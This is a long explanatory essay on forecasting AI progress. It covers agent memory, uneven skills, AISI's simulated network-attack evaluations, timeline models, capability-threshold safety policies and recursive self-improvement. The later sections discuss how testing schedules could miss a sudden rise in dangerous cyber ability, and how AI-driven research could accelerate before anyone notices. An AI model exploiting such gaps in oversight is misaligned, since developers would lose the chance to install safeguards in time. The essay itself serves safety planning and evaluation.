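The simplest substitute for memory is to keep the whole record in the context window. Suppose an assistant adds 10,000 tokens a day to its record and rereads all of it every morning. After 100 days the record is a million tokens long, and the assistant has read about 50 million. Total reading grows with the square of the length of the job, although software that stores partly processed text can reduce the computation required. The record also eventually outgrows any fixed window.

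Retrieval avoids this by searching the record for passages that seem relevant. It works less well as records pile up, because stale documents dominate the results and poor entries accumulate, according to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026). A search can also miss a fact whose relevance becomes clear only halfway through the reasoning. *Cortex* (2026) gives this as a reason to store knowledge in the weights, but says it is an open question whether that works better.

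Written notes are shorter than full records because the agent keeps only the lessons it has drawn. But a lesson can end up in the instructions for tasks it doesn't fit. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a code-repair rule that was learned from errors at the limits of a range and was later added to the instructions for sorting tasks.

Updating a neural network's weights to teach it something new can overwrite what it learned earlier, as researchers found in 1989.

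Several experiments in 2026 measured how much the substitutes achieve. The most informative, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four settings, such as one code repository and one database. The model worked through each setting's tasks in random order. The researchers scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

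With no memory, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping records of earlier attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning, which updated the weights after every round of attempts, raised it to 51.6%. So the text records alone produced about nine tenths of the total gain. Agents with these records looked up less about their surroundings, as one would hope, but they also often skipped inspecting the current task and checking their work. Reinforcement learning restored some of those habits.

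This is strong evidence that an agent can learn on the job without changing its weights, at least over a few dozen related tasks. No setting had more than 44 tasks, so the experiment can't show what happens over months. A better method of updating weights might also add more than two points.

Elaborate memory software doesn't yet seem to fix agents' trouble learning from experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench* that keeping the record of earlier work in context beat systems designed to manage memory. Both kinds of agent often failed to reuse what they had learned, or read too much into their latest observations.

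*Continual Learning Exam* looks more discouraging, but its low totals come largely from the rule that an agent must pass one level of a task to reach the next. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, has five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after a failure. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each level would do about as well, passing 46% of the levels and finishing 24% of the tasks. To find out how much poor memory contributes to the low totals, researchers would have to run the same agents with their memory switched off.

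### Other reasons for lasting unevenness

Other abilities besides memory might also lag for reasons unrelated to the shared factor. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives four reasons to expect AI to stay uneven even as it improves.

One deficit is in work that is hard to check. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable score, which maths and code provide, whereas a business strategy may take years to prove right or wrong. Another is in work that depends on context that nobody can paste into a model. Toner describes a colleague who manages the centre's finances through awkward web portals. Some of the written guidance is out of date, so the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception, and whether that person prefers a call or an email.

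Opponents are a third source of unevenness. A scientist using AI in the laboratory wants it to succeed, but an agent on the open web will meet people who try to trick it, and a military system has an enemy with strong reason to try. Finally, much work that looks purely mental depends on physical experience. Toner's husband, a chemist, had an adviser who could in principle have helped him over a video call, but the advice drew on decades of building and fixing equipment.

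Toner expects AI to make progress on many of these things and does not claim that it can never do them. Her argument relies more on examples than on measurements, although her point about checking is consistent with METR's finding that models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. If she is right, surpluses will last, as the missing-piece argument requires. But when there are more deficits, fixing any one of them releases less of the surplus. For example, an agent that could remember everything about the university's portals would still need people to trust it with exceptions.

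### A new kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that a single advance could remove most of the deficits at once. He expects a future type of AI that learns more like the brain does and has a fairly simple algorithm at its core. He thinks that once such a system does anything impressive that language models can't, it will take between zero and 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.

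He reasons that an incomplete version would look unimpressive because it would do only what language models already do, and do it worse. Benchmarks would therefore show almost no sign of it until the algorithm was nearly finished. He also challenges those who expect a slow transition to name what would slow it down. The obstacle would have to let the new systems do impressive things but keep them from reaching superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

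Critics of his argument raised computing power as an obstacle. The first version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and closing that gap could take years. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, so it would add to existing trends well before it was complete. A simple core may also take a long time to find. Modern language models can be explained in about 30 pages, yet researchers took many years to develop them.

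The two sides also disagree about what evolution implies. Yudkowsky's difficulty with the missing gear suggests that every component of the brain's algorithm was useful before the rest existed. But engineers copying a finished design don't have to follow the order in which it evolved. Although steam engines improved step by step from cruder machines, someone copying a modern one part by part may not have a working engine until the last part is in place.

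Correlations among today's benchmarks are weak evidence in this dispute, because the models tested are nearly all language models of broadly similar design. Byrnes's argument depends on partial versions being nearly useless, even when combined with existing systems. That seems less likely than not, given how hard developers look for any advantage, but nobody can test it yet because the system doesn't exist.

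### When a separate deficit causes a jump

Fixing a separate deficit produces a large, sudden gain only if many valuable tasks need the missing ability, nothing else substitutes for it well, a single change supplies it, and weaker versions of it bring little benefit.

Almost every job that lasts months requires remembering what happened in earlier weeks, and Hendrycks and colleagues call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck for current systems. But they do not measure economic value, and many jobs that need memory also need something else on Toner's list.

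How well a substitute works depends on how long the work lasts. Records kept in context captured most of the measured gain over a few dozen tasks, but they may fall well short over months. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) still describes current agents as unable to improve reliably over long deployments.

Whether one change could supply memory is more contested. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts advances into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and shifts that reshape the field. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition of AGI, and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close every gap in GPT-5's profile except memory storage, for which one standard breakthrough may be enough. The comparison with reasoning models suggests a modest jump. Around the time they arrived, progress on Epoch AI's index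 seemed to speed up to nearly twice its earlier rate, which is a steeper trend but far less than ten years of progress at once.

Memory also looks like several problems. An agent has to decide what to keep, find it when it is needed, apply it only where it fits, and avoid losing older knowledge. The agents that remembered their earlier attempts and then stopped checking their work had solved one of these problems and run into another.

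Memory most clearly fails the condition that weaker versions bring little benefit. According to Lawfare, the company Cursor updates one of its coding models several times a day, several labs carry information about users from one session to the next, and Claude writes itself summaries during long sessions. *When Memories Get Good* expects better notes and better use of long contexts to make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Others expect a bigger step. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that learning by updating a model's weights may be closer than people assume and could shorten the path to AGI. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as predicting that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, but the research published that autumn doesn't describe the problem as solved.

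Gradual improvement in memory could still bring a fairly quick change on long jobs. Suppose an agent keeps only its own notes and condenses them every week, preserving 90% of what matters each time. After half a year it has 6% left. If it preserves 99% each time, it has 77% left. That improvement would turn a useless assistant into a useful one for six-month projects but make little difference for one-week projects. As with per-step reliability, how sudden the change is depends on how long systems take to get from 90% to 99%.

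### From one system to an economy

Even a sudden gain in one ability may have a limited effect on an organisation, because other work then slows the organisation down. Suppose a research project consists of 100 hours of tasks, done one after another: 60 hours of desk work that needs no lasting memory, 30 hours of work that does, nine hours of laboratory work and one hour of getting approvals. If AI can do a task, it does it 100 times faster than a person.

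| Work that AI can do | Hours for the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| Desk work | 40.6 | 2.5 |
| Also work that needs memory | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Also laboratory work | 2.0 | 50 |
| Also approvals | 1.0 | 100 |

Adding memory makes the project 3.7 times faster and raises laboratory work's share of the remaining time from 22% to 83%. Speeding up the largest part of a job increases the share taken by the untouched parts, so easing one limit usually exposes another. An advance has its full effect only when it removes the last limit. If AI could already do the laboratory work and the approvals, adding memory would cut the project from 30.7 hours to one, a 31-fold gain.

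Michael Kremer's O-ring model applies this idea to economics. The model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, multiplies together the quality of every job in a production process, so one job done badly can spoil otherwise excellent work. This is the product formula for weakest-link tasks, with jobs in place of skills.

In the weak-links models of Charles Jones and others, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so abundance in one makes up for little of a shortage elsewhere. A standard formula for this is the same family of averages that Fourati applied to abilities, with $p$ below zero and the output of each task in place of each score. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, and AI makes the output of 99 of them unlimited while the last stays as it was. Total output then rises by a factor of

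$$0.01^{1/p}.$$

With $p = -1$ this is 100, with $p = -2$ it is 10, and with $p = -4$ it is about 3. Under the strict minimum, output doesn't rise at all. The effect of automating 99% of the economy therefore depends heavily on how well the plentiful goods can substitute for the scarce one.

People can also move to the work that remains. If 100 workers each did one task and AI takes over 99 of the tasks, all 100 workers can do the last one. Its output could then rise a hundredfold, and total output would rise with it even under the strict minimum. This fails if the workers can't learn the job, or if the last task depends on something that extra people can't speed up.

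In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky worries about limits of that second kind. His earlier essay series argued that AI able to automate all scientific and technological work would speed up progress dramatically. He asks what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of it. AI systems might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulatory approval, and the remaining 1% could hold growth far below what he had described. Real experiments also take time, however quickly AI can design them.

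Karnofsky accepts that his conclusions need extreme automation, but replies that the automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to make better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, if each helps to produce more of the others. In the weak-links formula, this means picking a smaller set of tasks that can grow without the scarce one. He concedes that he hasn't shown that AI could drive such growth without hitting human or other bottlenecks.

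## Which forecasts change

Forecasters often predict a distant date because AI lacks some skill, or predict smooth progress because the trend so far has been smooth. The table lists five such inferences, how well each holds under the two views of skills, and what evidence would show which view fits a particular case.

| Inference | If skills are separate | If skills overlap | Evidence to look for |
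|---|---|---|---|
| AI lacks skill X, so task Y is far off | Holds while X stays flat | Weak, since X rises with the rest | Progress on easier versions of X |
| The last skill will bring a large jump | Yes, if other skills have run ahead | Smaller, unless the task's demands are uneven | Performance when someone supplies the missing part |
| A jump will stay within tasks that need the skill | Yes, though many tasks may need it | No, it reaches every task near its threshold | Gains on tasks that don't need the skill |
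| There will be warning | Little in the success rate | Partial credit and rare successes rise first | The step at which failed attempts stop |
| A smooth index means an ability will arrive smoothly | No | Only if the task's curve is shallow | The gap between general and domain scores |

### What a missing skill says about dates

GPT-4 could solve almost no competition maths problems in March 2023, but GPT-5 solved most of them in August 2025. A forecaster who inferred from GPT-4's low score that competition maths was far off would have been wrong. The same inference about long-term memory storage would have been right, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models zero on it.

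A score can stay near zero whether or not the underlying skill is improving, so a forecaster needs results from easier versions of the task. GPT-4 had nearly mastered school word problems before competition scores rose, so models were clearly already getting better at maths. If scores on the easier versions stay flat while the general index climbs, the skill probably depends on something that developers aren't improving. The forecast then depends on when they start improving it, because a gap that has lasted for years may close quickly, as the gap in logic did with direct training.

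Task Y may also turn out not to need skill X. For example, agents have learned from earlier tasks by keeping text records, without any change to their weights.

### How large a jump, and how far it spreads

The best way to predict the size of a jump is to supply the missing part by hand and see how the system performs. The earlier experiments that did this had very different results. Help with managing context nearly eliminated GPT-6 Astra's failures on ARC-AGI-3, while lists of what was reachable helped Qwen3.5-27B on only one of three kinds of planning question. Such a trial can exaggerate the jump, because a person who supplies one step may also supply some of the judgment that later steps need.

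It is harder to tell from scores whether a gain came from one skill or from a general improvement. Suppose every task has a slope of 0.2, and the shared factor rises by five index points. A task at 50% success goes to 73%, one at 1% goes to 2.7%, and one at 99% goes to 99.6%. All three gained the same amount in log-odds, but someone looking at percentages would see a jump only on the first and might credit a skill specific to it. A new skill would instead raise the log-odds only of the tasks that need it. But nearly every long job needs lasting memory, so gains from that skill could be as widespread as those from a general improvement.

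### Where to look for warning

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, runs simulated attacks on small company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the average number of steps completed and the number of full successes.

The average can give an early warning. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at its first failure.

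| Per-step reliability | Attempts that finish | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |

As reliability rises from 80% to 90%, the average more than doubles while full successes remain rare. This is the expected warning when a shared factor drives every step.

Now suppose the model can never do step 20. As it improves at the other steps, the average approaches 19, but no attempt ever finishes. If a developer then raises step 20 to 98% like the others, the success rate goes from zero to 52% without any rare successes beforehand. The growing number of attempts that failed at step 20 was still a warning.

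Rare successes are also easy to miss. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. AISI found that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Earlier models may have had a small chance of finishing Cooling Tower that didn't show up in so few attempts.

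### A steady index and a faster cyber trend

Epoch AI's general index has recently risen about 15 points a year, and at that pace time horizons should double roughly every four months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that 80% time horizons for cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which is close to the rate expected from the general index. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

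The first revision alone shortened the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, which raises the horizon's growth in a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9.

Nobody knows how far above the trend the two newer models are. AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and both models succeeded at nearly all of them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, which understates what recent models can do. AISI says it is unclear whether the results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

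Some of the gain seems specific to cyber tasks. AISI calculates that METR's software horizons doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months with it, so the model barely changed the software trend. But METR's tasks are too short to measure Mythos Preview properly. The two models come from different companies, so one developer's unusual training probably isn't the whole explanation. Both companies may have trained heavily on cyber tasks, or many cyber tasks may have thresholds at about the same level.

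Either possibility would barely move a general index. Suppose an index is the average of 20 domains that each gain 15 points a year, and one of them suddenly gains an extra 45 points, or three years' worth. The index rises by an extra 2.25 points, about eight weeks of ordinary progress. Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate indices for maths, software and cyber on the same scale as the general one. A model that scores 160 for maths and 155 overall is as good at maths as a model with a general score of 160 would be expected to be. At the recent pace, that five-point gap equals four months of progress. The cyber index also uses benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so it is a partly independent check.

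The cyber results are sudden for someone defending a network, but probably not by the ten-year standard. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by nearly 50 million. On a trend this fast, even a jump equal to one year of progress is large.

### How forecasts of benchmark scores fared

Experts have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, underestimated progress on three older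 benchmarks.

The experts' forecast was slow compared with what the threshold equation implies. A rise from 14% to 33% is an increase of 1.1 in log-odds. If the index rises 15 points a year, this takes about four and a half months with ARC-AGI's slope and eleven months with WeirdML's much shallower slope. The median expert forecast four years, which is defensible only if one expects an unusually shallow curve or expects frontier progress to stall.

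The few problems that earlier models solved had also hinted at a higher score to come. A reader of the institute's survey pointed out that the top four models had each solved one of the 15 problems, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than that. A forecaster who pooled the models' results would have started from 20% instead of 7%. With only 15 problems, though, luck on one or two of them changes the score a lot.

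Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In December 2024, a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for the end of 2025 that somewhat overestimated benchmark results and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. The institute's results are good evidence against assuming that a low score will stay low. They are weaker evidence for sudden progress, because a steady rise through a threshold would also have exceeded the experts' forecasts.

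### From a required horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group starts from METR's time horizons, chooses the horizon that such a coder would need, and calculates when the trend will reach it. If the horizon is $H_0$ now, the requirement is $H^*$ and the doubling time is $T$, a simple version is

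$$\text{waiting time} = T\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}.$$

Suppose the horizon at 80% success is two hours and the requirement is one working year, about 2,000 hours. The horizon must then double ten times, which takes 45 months at 4.5 months per doubling.

The forecast dates depend heavily on the requirement. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut his requirement from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change, a shorter estimated doubling time and new data moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland requires 125 years of work. In a reply to readers of the AI Futures Project, Lifland started from Kokotajlo's settings and changed them one at a time. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moved the date from June to October 2028. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 moved it to December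 2029.

That second change is smaller than the simple formula implies. A 125-fold increase is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at 4.5 months each, but the date moved by only 14 months. The group's model lets doublings speed up. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and each one after it took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 45 months in total, and any finite requirement would be met before then.

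The forecasters reason that a system able to beat people at tasks of any length must have an infinite horizon, so the trend has to reach infinity in finite time. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's model objected that no coder needs an infinite horizon. A software engineer might do ten years of actual engineering in a career, so a system that reliably handles ten-year tasks is superhuman. The objection seems right about coding jobs, but it leaves open whether there are tasks people couldn't do in any amount of time.

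These numbers depend on the assumption that skills overlap, because the calculation treats everything a software engineer does as one ability that grows as the horizon lengthens. If the job also needs something that METR's tasks don't test, such as remembering why a team rejected a design last spring, a longer horizon might not be enough to automate it. The AI Futures Project concedes in its August 2026 update that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

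Horizons also differ greatly by task and by required reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years or decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicted a horizon of hours or days.

The August update adds two other methods. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an automated coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 would add less than four months, so the result depends much less on the requirement than a forecast based on horizons does. The other method extrapolates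 the leading company's revenue.

All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs to all three. The uplift estimates also rely heavily on engineers' own impressions of how much AI helps them. The forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. As of 24 November 2026, the AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update.

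The group's model has a setting for the question raised by the missing-piece argument, which is whether AI automates coding tasks nearly all at once as its capability rises, or leaves a long tail of tasks it can't do long after it has mastered most of them. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, suggests what might make up such a tail. If sound reasoning about evidence and trustworthy behaviour improve more slowly than technical skill, and neither can replace the other, uplift may stop growing on trend.

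### Safety policies with capability thresholds

Several AI developers have safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of a dangerous ability. Such a policy works only if the developer notices in time that a model is nearing that level. How early the developer must act depends on how steeply performance on the task rises, how often it tests and how long the safeguards take to install.

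Suppose the safeguards must be in place before a model succeeds at a dangerous task half the time, and installing them takes three months. With six-monthly tests, up to nine months can pass between a reassuring result and working safeguards. The frontier gains about 11 index points in that time. With monthly tests, it gains five. The developer must therefore start work as soon as the success rate reaches these levels:

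| Slope | Tests every six months | Tests every month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 29% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 8% |

A fixed margin, such as "start at 20%", is safe for tasks where the success rate rises slowly but too late for tasks where it rises steeply. A success rate of 0.4% is about one success in 250 attempts, so a short test would almost certainly record none. Testing more often, scoring easier versions of the task and counting completed steps all help.

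None of these margins protects against a separate deficit, because the success rate can stay at zero until someone fixes that deficit. Testers can instead supply the missing step themselves and measure how well the model does the rest. If the model succeeds with that one piece of help, the developer should prepare as though the help will soon be available.

Testing only when a new model is released also misses some improvements. AISI had already tested Mythos Preview when a later version of it finished Cooling Tower. AISI also found that performance in its network simulations would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. So a change in training, tools or token budget can be a reason to test again, even if the model's name stays the same.

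A general index helps set the testing schedule because it shows roughly how fast the shared factor is rising. Domain tests show when one ability has departed from that trend. Someone who planned around AISI's eight-month doubling time would have expected horizons to grow by a factor of 1.7 between six-monthly tests. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, they grow by a factor of 2.4, before allowing for the two models above the trend. A developer should not use a general score to decide whether to test a model, because a specialised model can score low overall yet be very capable in its own field.

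### Whether AI research could suddenly speed up

AI that improves AI research could make steady progress accelerate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed.

The estimate has three links. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, and a 1% gain in this efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch AI's index. More capable AI then makes research more productive, by an unknown amount for each index point. In the third link, 1% more research effort improves algorithms by about 1%, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. If each index point adds about 15% to research productivity, a 1% gain in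 efficiency leads to about 1% more research effort, and so to another 1% gain in efficiency. If each point adds more than that, the feedback sustains an acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive by the time of Mythos Preview, compared with roughly no gain in February 2025. Spreading that fourfold gain over 16 index points gives 9% per point. The calculation is very rough because it pairs a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high. But they expect the gain per point to rise as AI takes over more of the research.

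A gradual rise in that figure could have an abrupt effect. At 9%, an initial 1% gain in efficiency brings another 0.6%, then 0.3% and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. At 13%, the total is about 6.5%, and a little above 15% the total grows without limit. These figures treat the feedback as a series of separate rounds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly uses a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic, to argue that a system can cross into self-amplifying growth before any acceleration is visible, and that the crossing need not happen at any particular level of capability.

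Overlap between skills probably makes the start of an acceleration more gradual. If coding, experimental design and judgment about which ideas to pursue improve together, AI speeds up research a little more each year, and one final skill is less likely to suddenly complete an automated researcher.

Once an acceleration has started, however, overlap makes it more likely to continue. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some of the algorithms used in training. Suppose two processes each take half the computing power of a training run, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that process's computing needs to a tenth reduces the total by 45%, and eliminating them reduces it by 50%. The spurt then ends unless AI also becomes able to improve the other process, which is more likely when the skills overlap.

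Overlap also affects who would notice an acceleration. The researchers think "narrow" abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than "broad" ones. Narrow abilities cover work whose results a computer can check, such as optimising code. If these overlap little with the abilities most jobs require, AI research could speed up greatly while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

Other bottlenecks aren't skills, so overlap can't remove them. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and some algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs. In an extreme case the paper considers, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training. Data may also run short. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and can't rule out a long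 and rapid acceleration.

In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which counts both computing power and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median among 10 superforecasters was 8%. The samples are tiny, and the survey predates most of the evidence that AI helps with research. Since then, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic has found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

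### The best case for each view

People who expect sudden change can accept that skills overlap. Tasks demand some skills more than others, so an AI can still have a large surplus in some skills, and some deficits, such as a lack of lasting memory, hardly depend on a shared factor. Cyber performance has already exceeded its trend while the general index rose steadily. If research feedback is now at about 60% of the strength it needs and rising, the most important jump may still be ahead, and past trends in the index would give little warning of it.

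People who expect gradual change can point out that most apparent jumps look much smoother after adjusting for thresholds, and that they could often be predicted from weak models. Developers look for bottlenecks and train on them, people and tools make up for missing skills in the meantime, and fixing one weakness tends to expose the next. Even the two cyber models that beat AISI's trend belonged to a series that was already improving quickly. An automated researcher would still have to wait for experiments to run and for new data centres to open. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

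The case for gradual change is stronger for the economy as a whole, where many different bottlenecks remain, than for work that AI can do entirely on a computer and check easily, which includes much of cyber security and part of AI research. If AI got a year ahead of the trend in such work, a safety policy that relies on tests every six months would fall behind.
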